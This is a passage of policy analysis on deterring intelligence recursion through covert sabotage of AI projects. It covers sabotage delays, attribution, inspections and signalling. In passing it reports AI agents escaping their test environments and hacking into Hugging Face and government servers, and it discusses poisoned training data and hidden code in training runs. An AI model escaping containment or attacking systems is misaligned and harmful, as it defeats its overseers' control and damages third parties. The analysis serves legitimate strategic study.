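Even a developer's own public statements may not settle how much AI is accelerating its research. In October 2026, Google DeepMind's assessment of its newest model, the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), concluded that there was no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although AI was automating some components while humans remained involved. But on November 29 the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor behind its growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

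The two statements are compatible if "recursive self-improvement" means AI systems that help researchers design, train and debug their successors. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, notes that Kavukcuoglu did not go as far as claiming that the loop runs on its own. By the definition in *Superintelligence Strategy*, this is AI-assisted research, which is on the safe side of the line. But a foreign analyst would have to decide whether the October report or the November interview was the better guide, and whether Google had changed its methods in between.

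The figures don't make the choice easier. The News International reports that AI produced over 75% of the laboratory's production code. The share of code changes with roughly 75% AI involvement rose from about 44% in April to 91% in September, yet about 88% of changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions. A rival whose threshold was AI writing most of the code would have concluded that Google had crossed it, while a rival waiting for humans to drop out would have seen little cause for alarm. The figures also don't show who was deciding which experiments to run, which matters to a recursion at least as much as who writes the code.

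Forecasters have had the same difficulty. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, gave one automation milestone a 43% probability because it was unsure whether the system described in an announcement counted as "autonomous". It also notes that Google lists its thresholds for automating and accelerating AI research as not reached. It gives a roughly 31% chance that Google will report crossing one of its alert thresholds before the end of 2027.

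Researchers who study the question directly are also uncertain. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) report in *When AI Builds AI* that the leading companies rely more and more on AI systems in their research, and some observers take this as a sign that full automation is coming. But Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that the available data are mainly tests of what models can do, which may not reflect how much research AI has taken over.

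Better spying can't remove the uncertainty about how much of a developer's progress comes from AI. An agency that copied every document in the building would have only the developer's own measurements, and the developer may not know the answer either.

### Inspections in place of spying

Hendrycks and colleagues would like states to rely less on espionage. They argue that a state can use the threat of a maiming attack to demand inspections, which would help it tell destabilizing projects from ordinary services. Their model is the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries allowed unarmed flights over their territory to show that they were not hiding missile deployments. More speculatively, they imagine AI inspectors that would examine a datacenter's code and commands on site and report only whether it complies with the agreed limits, without the risk that a human inspector might carry away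 trade secrets.

Abecassis thinks this reasoning is circular. A state needs inspections to learn whether its rival has crossed the red line, but it is supposed to obtain them by threatening to attack a rival that has crossed it. He suggests the state would instead have to threaten other targets, such as harmless AI projects or assets unrelated to AI, until the rival let inspectors in. He says such threats seem to be unprecedented, and he expects states to resist them as blackmail.

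A state can partly avoid this circular problem by making a demand on the basis of suspicion. Satellite pictures and a few intercepted messages may be enough to ask about a particular site, and a refusal would count as further evidence. But a company with nothing dangerous to hide might also refuse, to protect its commercial secrets. A state that treated every refusal as proof of guilt would again be attacking on poor intelligence.

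Hendrycks and Khoja see the threat of sabotage as a starting point for cooperation. They argue that governments will not rush to accept inspectors without a strong reason, and that fear of sabotage would give them one. They also doubt that wary rivals would agree to halt development unless each could detect and stop the other's violations. They describe recent work on verification as early but promising.

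Inspections would do more to prevent false alarms than missed breakthroughs. The owner of an ordinary datacenter has good reason to prove that it is ordinary, but a government planning a secret recursion would keep the site off any list it gave to inspectors. An annual visit is also of little use against a recursion that takes six months, so inspectors would need continuous access or instruments that stay on site. They would have to check what the chips were doing as well as count them, because a laboratory can run a recursion on the same chips as its commercial services.

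### Earlier red lines

Abecassis would set the red line earlier, at something outsiders can count. He proposes deterring either the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of enough of them in datacenters to develop frontier AI. He aims to stop advanced AI development well before it reaches automated research, and accepts that this would delay some of its benefits.

Such a line would be much easier to monitor. Hendrycks and colleagues propose tracking chips with methods such as sales licenses, cameras that reveal tampering, and chips that report their own location. The main purpose is to keep chips away from terrorists and smugglers, but two governments could use the same methods to count each other's chips. An earlier line would also leave more time between a violation and its worst consequences, so an agency could check a suspicious report before acting on it.

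A limit on computing power would not solve the problem that DeepSeek's R1 exposed. If developers learn to build equally capable models with fewer chips, states may have to keep lowering the limit. They would also be threatening much ordinary business. The News International reports that Alphabet plans to spend nearly $205 billion on infrastructure in 2026. A limit set above the size of existing datacenters would not prevent a recursion inside one of them, while a lower limit would require companies to switch off equipment they had just bought.

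That dilemma gets worse as companies build more. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, quotes researchers who want international tracking of AI hardware to begin soon because delay will make it harder. Clark himself thinks society should at least be able to stop. Abecassis asks why governments have not already threatened or sabotaged one another's AI work, apart from imposing export controls. They may not yet consider it dangerous enough, or some may have begun sabotage covertly, and an outsider can't easily tell which.

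Hendrycks and Khoja write that if a recursion proves too close to superintelligence to serve as the trigger, the inspections that MAIM encourages could help states commit to earlier red lines with wider safety margins. They therefore disagree with Abecassis mostly about the order of events. They expect deterrence to produce the transparency that makes a better line possible, whereas he thinks deterrence needs the better line from the start.

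A count of chips could also support an agreement that doesn't depend on sabotage. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr prefers mutual restraint, assurance and resilience to threats of preventive war. Governments that chose his approach would still want to know how many chips the other side had, but they would dispute an inaccurate count before attacking over it.

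## How much covert sabotage can delay an AI project, and who can tell

The delay covert sabotage causes to a rival's AI project depends on what the attacker damages, how long the damage goes unnoticed, and whether the developer has an undamaged backup.

### What sabotage can damage and how developers recover

An interrupted or corrupted training run is the easiest sabotage damage to repair, because the developer can fix the security hole and resume from a saved copy of the model. Developers already save copies at intervals, partly because large clusters of chips often break down on their own.

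Saved copies of a model help less if the fault is in the training data, because every copy saved after the model learned from the bad data carries the effects. Engineers have to find the bad data, remove it, and go back to a copy saved before the model learned from it. If several models share the data, engineers may have to do this for each one.

Hardware sabotage can slow the work without damaging the model. The covert options that Hendrycks and colleagues list include attacks that make chips fail more often. If failures cut a cluster's capacity by 10%, a 90-day run would take 100 days, and the company might blame a bad batch of chips. The cluster would recover once the company found and replaced the faulty ones.

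A developer can also lose trust in a finished model, but only after it discovers the intrusion. Once it knows that outsiders could change its systems, it can't be sure it has found every change. It may hold back a model that works well, and its government may refuse to use the model for anything sensitive. The developer then has to examine the model until it is satisfied, or train another one in conditions it trusts.

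### An illustrative delay calculation

Suppose a training run should take 90 days and someone tampers with it on day 30. If the developer has a clean copy from that day, the delay equals the time between tampering and discovery plus the time for repairs. Discovery on day 40, followed by five days of repairs, delays the run by 15 days. If nobody notices until day 90, the developer has to repeat 60 days of work and make the same repairs, for a delay of 65 days.

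A developer that can't tell when the tampering happened may not trust any of its saved copies. If it discovers the problem on day 90 and starts again, it loses the 90 days of work and the five days of repairs, or 95 days in total.

The delay in this calculation does not depend on how sophisticated the attack is. Engineers lose six days if they discover an elaborate operation the next day, but more than two months if a modest one stays hidden until the end. If the damage is too slight, though, the developer may decide that the model is good enough and lose no time. The attacker therefore has to do enough damage that the developer will want to redo the work, but little enough that nobody investigates for weeks.

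The calculation covers only one run of a larger project. Other teams continue their research during the repairs, and a company with spare chips may be able to repeat the lost work faster than it did the first time. But a company that never finds the tampering may blame its own design, abandon a good idea, and spend months on a worse one, a loss that could be larger than any of the figures above.

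### Comparison with the American lead

Estimates of the American lead over China in late 2026 mostly fall between six and nine months. In October, Jake Sullivan, a former US national security adviser, put it at about six months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). In November, Dan Wang estimated six to nine months in *America and China*, an article in the Hoover Institution's magazine, Freedom Frequency.

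Tests of particular models earlier in the year gave similar results. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and placed it about eight months behind the frontier. In July, CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2, released in June by the Chinese company Z.ai, was about as capable overall as an American model from the previous December. The research group Epoch AI found that the gap averaged seven months from 2023 to late 2025 and ranged from four to 14 months.

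| Day of discovery | Developer's response | Delay | Share of a six-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Returns to the copy from day 30 | 15 days | 8% |
| 40 | Starts again | 45 days | 25% |
| 90 | Returns to the copy from day 30 | 65 days | 36% |
| 90 | Starts again | 95 days | 53% |

Two of the most damaging attacks would erase a six-month lead, and three would erase a nine-month lead. It would take twelve of the mildest attacks to erase even six months. Delaney's estimate of whether China could hold America back assumed a delay of at least six months, which is much longer than a single corrupted run would cause.

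These comparisons treat the United States as one project, but it has several leading developers. *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (祁, 2026), a Chinese commentary on why American models have pulled ahead again, describes a ranking by the testing firm Artificial Analysis in which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google dominate the top ten. The best model scores 65, the best from each of the other two companies scores 62, and the leading Chinese model, in twelfth place, scores 47. If China completely stopped the top company's work, the other two would still be 15 points ahead of its best developer. To close the national gap, it would have to slow all three. Sabotaging one company makes more sense if that company alone is about to begin an intelligence recursion.

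The same ranking shows that any measure of the gap is only approximate. Artificial Analysis made its tests harder in late October, and 祁 notes that the Chinese model had ranked fourth in the world under the earlier tests.

Each day of delay also doesn't necessarily bring the follower a day closer. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), an analysis for the research organization Forethought, estimates that extra computing power might let a leading American laboratory do research about 1.9 times as fast as an equally capable Chinese one. If so, during a 65-day American stoppage the Chinese laboratory would do as much research as the American one normally does in about 34 days.

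Chinese developers also get some of their progress from American ones. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) list smuggled chips, espionage, and distillation (training a model on the answers of a stronger one). They are discussing a voluntary American slowdown, but their reasoning also applies to a forced one, because delaying an American model delays the chance to copy it. This would matter little at first, while Chinese developers were still learning from models already on sale, and more as they caught up.

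### Delay and denial

In MIRI's critique, Abecassis expects sabotage to delay an AI project without stopping it, partly because of saved copies. Another reason is that hardware attacks struggle to reach enough machines, because datacenters have different equipment and operators, and the operators can cut the power once they see what is happening. Even Stuxnet damaged only a fraction of the centrifuges it might have reached. Wildeford and Delaney add that a developer can move its training to another site.

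*Superintelligence Strategy* is inconsistent about how much sabotage can achieve. Hendrycks and colleagues write that states seeking a monopoly "must assume competitors will maim their project before it nears completion", which implies that sabotage can prevent completion. In the same passage they expect a stalemate that "postpones the emergence of superintelligence", which requires only delay. Abecassis's argument against the stronger claim is more convincing, because nothing in the published case for MAIM explains how hidden attacks would stop a well-funded developer from eventually completing a run free of sabotage.

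The weaker claim is easier to defend, because an attacker can strike more than once. If every 90-day run lost 15 days to sabotage, the project would advance at about 86% of its normal speed. If every run lost 65 days, it would advance at 58%. The effort spent on defense, which Hendrycks and Khoja also count, would slow it further. If security took up a tenth of the project's remaining capacity, its speed would fall to about 52%, and two years of work would take nearly four. A slowdown of that size would give Hendrycks and Khoja much of what they want, since they see MAIM as temporary.

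Repeated attacks may become less effective, however. Barnett and Scher warned that each attack uses up a method, and a developer that has found one intrusion will look harder for the next. If the first attack delayed a project by 65 days and each later one caused half the delay of the one before, the total would never exceed 130 days, which is short of a six-month lead. The burden of defense may also fall, since a company that has rebuilt its systems securely doesn't have to rebuild them every year. To keep delaying the project, an attacker would therefore have to find new openings as fast as the developer closes old ones.

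The effect of sabotage also depends on whether both sides are under attack. In the policy games Abecassis has seen, the United States and China sabotaged each other, and both kept advancing, though more slowly. That leaves the gap between them roughly unchanged but postpones the moment when either might lose control of a system. A state that fears a runaway AI gains something from the delay, even if one that fears American dominance does not.

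### Whether the attacker can tell that it worked

Because training is unpredictable, a saboteur can go undetected but also can't tell how much the sabotage achieved, since nobody knows how good the model would have been without it.

Suppose that healthy models score 100 on average, with scores following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, and that successful tampering lowers the average to 90. The attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that the tampering worked, then learns that the finished model scored 92. A tampered model is only about 1.35 times as likely as a healthy one to get that score, so the attacker's confidence rises from 50% to 57%.

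Heavier damage would be easier for the attacker to confirm, but also easier for the developer to notice. If successful tampering lowered the average to 70 and the model scored 72, the attacker could be about 98% confident that the tampering had worked. But the developer would see a result nearly three standard deviations below what it expected, and would start searching for a cause.

The developer can reduce its uncertainty more easily than the attacker can, because it can repeat part of the run from a saved copy and compare the results. The attacker usually sees only one outcome, and may learn of it through an informant or an intercepted message. To learn what the engineers think went wrong, the attacker has to keep spying on them after the sabotage. If the developer discovers the intrusion, it can secretly continue its work on another system and let the attacker go on believing that the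 project has stalled.

A government that wrongly thinks it has crippled a project may stop watching it closely. If it wrongly thinks its sabotage failed, it may launch an unnecessary open attack. The earlier argument for trying covert sabotage first assumed that the attacker would learn whether it had failed. If the results are unclear, the attacker may decide whether to launch missiles without knowing.

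### Whether the target can tell attack from malfunction

In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that when rivals can penetrate each other's military computer systems, a commander whose equipment fails can't tell whether the failure is an enemy's doing or the commander's own fault. An AI developer with a disappointing model faces the same uncertainty.

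Ordinary setbacks are common enough to hide a good deal of sabotage. According to Parrack, failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks to months without any foreign sabotage. A delay of 15 or even 65 days would not stand out among such setbacks.

Even after engineers find proof of an attack, they still have to decide which saved copies to trust. If the developer that discovers the attack on day 90 returns to the copy from day 30, it loses 65 days. If it later finds that this copy was corrupted too, it has to start again and loses another 90. Starting again immediately loses 95 days. The two choices have the same average delay when the chance of a corrupted copy is one in three, since 65 + (90 × ⅓) = 95. If the chance is higher, starting again immediately loses less time on average. An attacker can therefore cause extra delay by making the developer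 doubt its earlier copies, even if they were never corrupted.

Fearon thinks this kind of doubt could make peace slightly more likely if it affected both sides about equally, because leaders who don't trust their own systems will hesitate to start a complicated military operation. A government unsure whether it could trust its most powerful model might hesitate too. But the commander in Fearon's example holds back because he or she doubts that a future attack would succeed, while a developer with a failed training run has to explain something that has already happened. During a tense race, the developer's government may prefer to blame a rival, even if the real cause is a bug.

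### Whether anyone can establish who did it

A target that knows it was attacked may have several plausible suspects. Wildeford and Delaney expect advanced AI to make attribution harder by imitating another country's coding style and operating habits. They also suggest that autonomous systems with no clear operator could carry out attacks.

Investigators who find an intruder in a developer's systems now have to consider that it might be another company's runaway software, with no government behind it. Parrack describes how OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments in the summer of 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI has since notified more than 100 organizations about misbehavior by its agents.

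Convincing outsiders that a rival sabotaged a project is harder than reaching that conclusion privately. An intelligence agency may know who was responsible from a source inside the rival's government, but it can't show allies the evidence without endangering that source. Allies also have reasons to be skeptical, because a company with a bad model would much rather blame foreign spies than its own engineers, and a government looking for an excuse to retaliate may welcome that explanation.

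Attribution matters most to a target that wants to prevent the next attack by threatening retaliation. According to the introduction to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, which summarizes a chapter by Karl Mueller, a large missile strike would be obvious, while cyberattacks, sabotage and assassinations could remain covert and so undermine threats of punishment. The target would then have to rely on better security.

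### Security at AI developers

Security at AI laboratories was still inadequate in late 2026, more than a year after Hendrycks and Khoja judged it poor at most of them. In October, Parrack wrote that the leading developers were not on track to protect themselves against a state and would probably need help. Parrack bases this on a 2024 RAND report, so the claim is better evidence that the problem is difficult than of exactly how secure any company is today.

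Parrack's main concern is theft, and protection against theft doesn't automatically prevent sabotage. A thief needs to copy a model once and get it out of the building, while a saboteur doesn't have to take anything but needs to make a change and keep it hidden. A company could be very good at stopping large files from leaving its network and still be slow to notice that one of its own employees had altered the data.

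OpenAI had trouble with its agents getting out, which is a different weakness from letting a saboteur in. But a company that has difficulty keeping track of what its own software is doing will probably also have difficulty spotting someone else's software.

### Whether AI favors attackers or defenders

AI tools help people find software flaws, which attackers can exploit and defenders can fix. Fearon expects advanced AI to help attackers penetrate military systems faster. He adds in a footnote that it should also help defenders find and disable intrusions, so the overall effect is unclear if both sides have it. If only one side has it, he thinks that side's advantage could be large, at least for a while.

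Hendrycks and colleagues think attackers have a strong advantage in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. This advantage is most relevant to open attacks on the power plants that supply datacenters. Plants run old equipment that their owners can't easily take offline for repairs. An AI company can change its own software in hours and has some of the world's best programmers to do it, so attackers may have less of an advantage when they covertly sabotage one.

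Import AI (2026), Jack Clark's newsletter, quotes a UK AI Security Institute finding that recent open-weight models, which anyone can download, are as good at hacking as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. This comparison used 70 tests of narrow skills, and the open models were somewhat further behind on long exercises. Covert sabotage of a training run would be more like a long exercise, since the intruder has to get in, understand an unfamiliar system and remain unnoticed.

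In July, a joint assessment by UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, performed significantly below the most recent frontier models at hacking. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the British institute nonetheless saw "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse" in open models' growing abilities. Nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it, so the number of groups capable of a serious intrusion will keep growing, and each attack will have more possible suspects.

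These tests measure how well a model breaks in, not how quickly a defender with the same model fixes the flaw, so they do not show whether attackers or defenders are gaining. They do suggest that the balance differs by country. American companies can search their own systems for flaws with better models than Chinese developers have built, while Chinese companies have to defend themselves against the country with the strongest hacking tools. But Chinese intelligence services can also use foreign models and skilled people. For now, a state that wants to get into an American laboratory probably still can, mainly because the laboratory's ordinary security is weak. Better models will help American companies defend themselves only if the companies fix the flaws the models find.

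## Whether hidden sabotage can warn a rival

Unnoticed sabotage can delay a laboratory's work, but it gives the rival government no reason to change its plans. Hendrycks and colleagues write that readiness to maim rival projects "must be common knowledge", yet they favor attacks that "leave few overt signs of intrusion".

A state that announces its sabotage policy but hides each operation only partly resolves the conflict. Rivals are more likely to believe a threat if they have seen someone carry it out, and the state is hiding the operations that would convince them.

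By late 2026, people were discussing the general threat in public. In September, *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) described a report that raised the possibility of attacking Chinese datacenters. But a former official can't commit a government. Earlier in the year, Mazarr saw little sign that officials in either Washington or Beijing were thinking this way. *Against racing to AGI* applies an old worry about nuclear weapons to MAIM: the regime works only if the important people already believe in it, and someone always fails to hear about it.

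Even when both sides know about an attack, it may not be common knowledge. Suppose Velland, the target in the earlier invented case, finds Orsia's tampering but keeps quiet to watch the intruders. Orsia wrongly concludes that nobody noticed and tries something harsher, although Velland's leaders may already have been considering a compromise.

### What a racing state has to believe

Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, cites Henry Kissinger's description of deterrence as the product of capability, will and belief. A powerful and determined state therefore deters nobody if its rival doesn't believe the threat.

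Suppose restraint is worth 0 to a racing state, success is worth 100, and losing the project to sabotage is worth −10. Let p be the chance its leaders assign to that loss. Racing is worth 100(1 − p) − 10p, which is better than restraint until p reaches 100 ÷ 110, or about 91%. If losing the project is worth −100, the threshold falls to 50%.

Only the leaders' estimate of the chance of sabotage enters the calculation, so a true chance of 99% could still deter nobody. The leaders have to estimate how likely the rival is to notice the project in time, decide to attack, and succeed. If they put each step at 90%, p is about 73%, which is enough when the loss is 100 but not when it is 10. To reach the 91% needed when the loss is 10, they would have to put each step at about 97%.

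Leaders have some reason to doubt that rivals are so capable. Barnett and Scher warn that governments are slow and may not develop methods of sabotage quickly enough. A state can also make itself harder to stop. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want to make the American AI ecosystem more resilient in order to deter conflict. If that worked, American leaders would lower their estimate of p, and threats of sabotage would deter them less.

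If the RAND objection is right that halting a project is about as bad for a state as having it maimed, the threshold is higher still. Restraint is then worth −10 rather than 0, the same as racing and losing the project, while racing and succeeding is worth 100. Racing is therefore the better choice whenever p, the chance of losing the project, is below 100%.

The objection weakens if the victim of sabotage loses more than the program. If restraint is worth −10 and a sabotaged project −100, the threshold is 55%. But hidden sabotage is poorly suited to imposing the extra loss, because a government suffers humiliation, frightened investors and dread of the next attack only if somebody knows there was an attack. If everyone blames a bug, the victim loses little beyond the work.

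### What a failed training run tells the target

Training often goes wrong without sabotage, so a failure alone should only slightly increase engineers' suspicion of it. Suppose they initially think there is a 10% chance that a rival is tampering with their training run. If the run would produce a disappointing model 90% of the time with tampering and 60% of the time without it, a disappointing model should raise their estimate to about 14%.

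Out of 1,000 such runs, a rival would have tampered with 100, of which 90 would fail. Of the 900 untouched runs, 540 would also fail. Sabotage would therefore account for 90 of the 630 failures, or 14%, so a failure would raise the engineers' suspicion of sabotage only slightly from the initial 10%.

Now suppose they also find a trace that appears in 90% of sabotaged runs but only 1% of untouched ones. Out of 1,000 runs, 100 of them sabotaged, the trace would appear in 90 sabotaged runs and nine untouched ones, so the probability they assign to sabotage should rise from the original 10% to 91%.

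This figure matches the deterrence threshold only by coincidence. The engineers are 91% sure about what has already happened, whereas the threshold concerns whether a rival will stop the project. To connect the two, suppose the company's government thinks its project has a 90% chance of being stopped if a rival is already attacking it, and a 20% chance otherwise. Its estimate of p starts at 27%. The unexplained failure raises this to 30%, and the signature raises it to 84%. An estimate of 84% is enough to deter a government that would lose 100, but not one that would lose only 10.

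Signatures are also becoming harder to interpret. The Straits Times' *US v China* (2026) reports that during President Xi Jinping's September visit to Washington, news broke that an OpenAI model had hacked Australian government servers. If runaway software left similar traces in 5% of runs that no government had sabotaged, the same signature would raise the estimated probability of state sabotage to only 67%.

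A well-known policy of sabotage would make engineers more suspicious from the start. If rivals' open threats had already led them to put the chance of sabotage at 50%, a disappointing run with no signature would raise their estimate to 60%. The rival's reputation would therefore deter them to some extent, and even an accident would add to that effect. But the engineers would be just as suspicious after an accident as after an attack, so they would learn very little about what the rival wanted.

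Governments can come under suspicion without leaving direct evidence, because observers ask who wanted the outcome. In *Cover Stories*, Joseph and Malis (2026) model how a government can reduce this suspicion by taking a public action that offers another explanation for its success. For example, a state sabotaging an AI project might also tighten export controls, so that the developer blames a shortage of parts. This would help the saboteur avoid blame, but it would make the sabotage even less likely to warn the rival.

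### Whether the threat needs an author

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM doesn't depend on attribution. This holds for a general fear of sabotage. A company that expects half its training runs to fail has less reason to pay for them, even if it doesn't know who is causing the failures.

But "Superintelligence Strategy" also proposes tying threats to an intelligence recursion, so that rivals will choose safer methods. For that to work, a rival has to believe that it will be safer if it changes its behavior.

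Suppose a company can choose between a recursion worth 100 and slower, human-led research worth 40, and would lose 10 if either were sabotaged. If it expects an unknown enemy to stop either project with 80% probability, the recursion is worth 12 on average and the slower research is worth nothing. The company will choose the recursion, if it continues at all. If it expects the chance of sabotage to be only 10% for the slower research alone, that research is worth 35 on average and is the better choice.

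The threat gives the company a reason to stop the recursion only to the extent that stopping lowers its risk of attack. An anonymous attack raises that risk whether the company stops or continues, because the company doesn't know whether the attacker objects to the recursion, wants to help a competitor, or would object to any American or Chinese progress in AI. The company also has nobody to ask for an assurance that the attacks will end.

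In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller writes that positive inducements tend to work best when the benefits continue but depend on good behavior. An end to sabotage could be such a benefit, but an unknown saboteur can't offer it convincingly because the target can't tell whether a month without sabotage is a reward or only a pause.

A public threat can help a victim infer who sabotaged it and why, even if the saboteur doesn't claim each operation. If China had said that it would disrupt any American recursion, and a company's systems failed a week after the company began one, American officials would have a good idea of who had acted. They could still be wrong, because Russia could have carried out the attack knowing that China would be blamed. But if both countries had announced the same red line, it would matter less which one was responsible, because the Americans would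 have to stop the same activity to satisfy either.

### Whether early attacks carry a message

Hendrycks and Khoja also reply that early escalations "themselves act as a message that a line has been crossed". They offer this as a fallback for the worst case, in which other forms of communication have failed. By then the target may already misunderstand the red line, so an ambiguous attack would be especially hard for it to interpret correctly.

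Delaney points out that Russia is deterred from bolder incursions into NATO airspace even though nobody knows exactly what would get one of its aircraft shot down. But if NATO did shoot one down, Russia would know about it and know what the aircraft had been doing. A company whose model turns out badly may not know whether it was sabotaged, or what it did to prompt the sabotage.

A missed warning can also mislead an attacker who, as Hendrycks and Khoja suggest, takes a rival's persistence as a sign of belligerence. Suppose the attacker initially sees a 30% chance that the rival is belligerent. A belligerent rival would always continue its project, and a peaceful one that understood the warning would continue only 10% of the time. If the project continues, the attacker should become 81% confident that the rival is belligerent.

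That assumes the rival received the warning. If there was only a 50% chance that it did, and a peaceful rival that missed the warning would carry on as before, the attacker's confidence should rise to only 44%. An attacker that forgets this will think a rival that missed the warning is defying it, and its error will be larger the more carefully it hid the attack.

### Secret signals between governments

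Some historical evidence suggests that hidden acts can communicate. In *Covert Communication*, Carson and Yarhi-Milo (2017) used declassified documents to study secret Soviet and American interventions in the wars in Angola and Afghanistan. They found that local allies and rival governments noticed these interventions and used them to judge how determined the intervening power was.

They give three reasons why secret aid to fighters could be convincing. The intervening government spent resources it couldn't recover, it risked a stronger response from the other side, and its leaders risked political trouble at home. A government that didn't care about the outcome would have been less willing to do this.

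According to Lawfare's discussion of Carson's book *Secret Wars*, great powers sometimes knew about each other's covert activity and cooperated in keeping it secret to limit escalation. The book's cases include air combat between Soviet and American forces in the Korean War. Two governments can therefore both know about activity that they hide from the public, which is enough for some kinds of deterrence.

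Sabotaging an AI project would send a weaker signal than supplying weapons to an army. Troops easily notice the new weapons they face, while a corrupted training run may look like a software fault. Mueller notes that some ways of attacking AI targets would require very little investment, so a successful operation might show the attacker's skill without showing much determination. Deniability also makes the signal less credible, because it reduces the attacker's risk of a strong response.

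In *Article Review 76*, an otherwise favorable review of Carson and Yarhi-Milo's article, O'Rourke (2017) asks why a target wouldn't take secrecy as a sign of weakness. Covert action usually costs less and carries less risk than open action, so a state that chooses it may be showing how little it is prepared to do. O'Rourke counted 66 covert American attempts at regime change during the Cold War and only six overt ones. In cases such as Guatemala in 1954, American policymakers knew that an invasion was more likely to succeed but did not think the stakes justified one.

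Carson and Yarhi-Milo answer that the target will consider what else the government could realistically have done. If open force is plainly out of the question, covert action looks bold compared with diplomacy or doing nothing. Open force is largely ruled out between nuclear-armed rivals, so Beijing might take American sabotage of a Chinese laboratory seriously even if it were secret. But if the sabotage is impressive because open force is ruled out, it is poor evidence that missiles would follow. O'Rourke notes that the main message in the historical cases sometimes seems to be only that the state was willing to intervene covertly. The lower rungs of MAIM's escalation ladder are supposed to warn of the upper ones, but the threat of open attack also needs other evidence to be credible.

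### What it costs to reveal a capability

A state could make its threat more believable by showing what it can do. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, explain why this is difficult for capabilities that depend on secrecy. A concealed capability has no deterrent effect. If the state merely claims to have the capability, rivals may not believe it. If the state demonstrates the capability, rivals may find a defense, which would remove both its military and deterrent value.

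The United States had the last of these problems with submarines. In the 1960s it was very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines, and it kept this secret for fear that the Soviets would make them quieter. A spy ring revealed the capability, and the United States took years to recover part of what it had lost.

Green and Long suggest asking how unique a capability is and how easily the rival could counter it. In 1983, after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner, the Reagan administration released intercepted Soviet radio traffic to show that Moscow was lying. The method was not unique, and the Soviet air defense bureaucracy would probably resist an expensive overhaul. The United States reportedly kept quiet about an electronic warfare program called CANOPY WING, because the Soviets could fairly easily have fixed the weaknesses it exploited.

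*Conceal or Reveal?*, Green and Long's longer study, gives a similar rule in its summary. States are more likely to reveal a capability when they could duplicate it if they lost it, and when they doubt that the rival can respond with countermeasures.

This rule usually favors concealing the methods of covert sabotage against an AI company, because the company can fix its software much faster than a utility can protect an old power plant. Methods suited to open attack are therefore safer to reveal than those suited to covert sabotage, even though covert sabotage comes earlier on the ladder.

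The number of methods an attacker has in reserve also matters. Suppose it has five independent ways to stop a project, each with a 40% chance of working. Together they give it a 92% chance, just above the 91% threshold. If it reveals one and the rival fixes that weakness, the remaining four give it an 87% chance, which is below the threshold. With six methods at the start, it could reveal one and still have a 92% chance. An attacker with only one method would have no way to stop the project after revealing it, if the rival fixed the weakness.

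The rival doesn't know how many methods the attacker has left, and this can help the attacker. After seeing one successful intrusion, the rival may assume there are others. Or it may assume it has found the only one, especially if its engineers say they have solved the problem.

A state can sometimes show an effect while hiding its cause. In the 1980s, according to Green and Long, the United States let the Soviets learn that its stealth aircraft worked while feeding them false information about how they worked. A CIA assessment in 1988 found no evidence that the Soviets had built a system to counter the aircraft. Holmes recommends the same approach for weapons generally, disclosing enough to convince the right people that a force can do something but withholding the technical details.

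This is harder with sabotage inside a rival's own systems. The Soviets could not take a stealth bomber apart, but an AI company can examine its own computers as closely as it likes. If the attacker proves it has been inside, the company knows where to start looking.

### When the target is a private company

Much of the research on deterrence assumes that one government sends a message to another. Delaney notes that private companies make many of the key decisions about AI in the United States. If China sabotaged an American laboratory, the laboratory's engineers would encounter the operation before anyone in Washington did.

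The company may prefer to keep the incident secret. Admitting that foreign agents had altered a model could frighten customers and investors and invite regulation. A company raising money for its next datacenter would have particular reason to call the problem a technical setback. Its executives may also think about the threat differently from a government, because they care about competitors and their share price, while Beijing wants American officials to worry about war.

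Suppose there is a 60% chance that the company recognizes an attack, a 50% chance that it then tells the U.S. government, and a 50% chance that officials connect the attack to the company's plans for a recursion rather than to, say, attempted theft. The government would get the intended warning about 15% of the time. The attacker might nonetheless assume that U.S. officials understood the warning and chose to continue the project.

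Officials who understand the warning may still be reluctant to act on it. MIRI suggests that governments may let companies push ahead because they fear any intervention would spoil their country's chance of winning. Mueller adds that a powerful private sector can resist costly security measures if it is not convinced it needs them. Companies may resist a demand to stop a recursion even more strongly, since complying would cost them far more than better security.

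Secrecy inside the attacking government can add to the confusion. Green and Long describe how the United States limits access to its most secret programs so strictly that very few people have a full picture of them. Even in classified war games, many players know so little about these capabilities that one American wargamer called them "magic pixie dust". A diplomat with no access to a sabotage program could sincerely assure the other side that no such program exists. The target would then have to weigh that assurance against the damage to its computers.

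China's government controls its AI companies more closely than the American government controls its own, so it would probably learn of sabotage at one of its laboratories sooner. The same operation could therefore warn China but fail to warn the United States, which would make a regime that depends on mutual warnings uneven.

### Ways to warn without an open attack

A state that wants to warn a rival has options short of an attack that shuts down a datacenter. The easiest is to claim, without proof, that it has tampered with the rival's model. Delaney suggests that China could insert hidden code into American training runs, or just say that it had, and so undermine American trust in the models.

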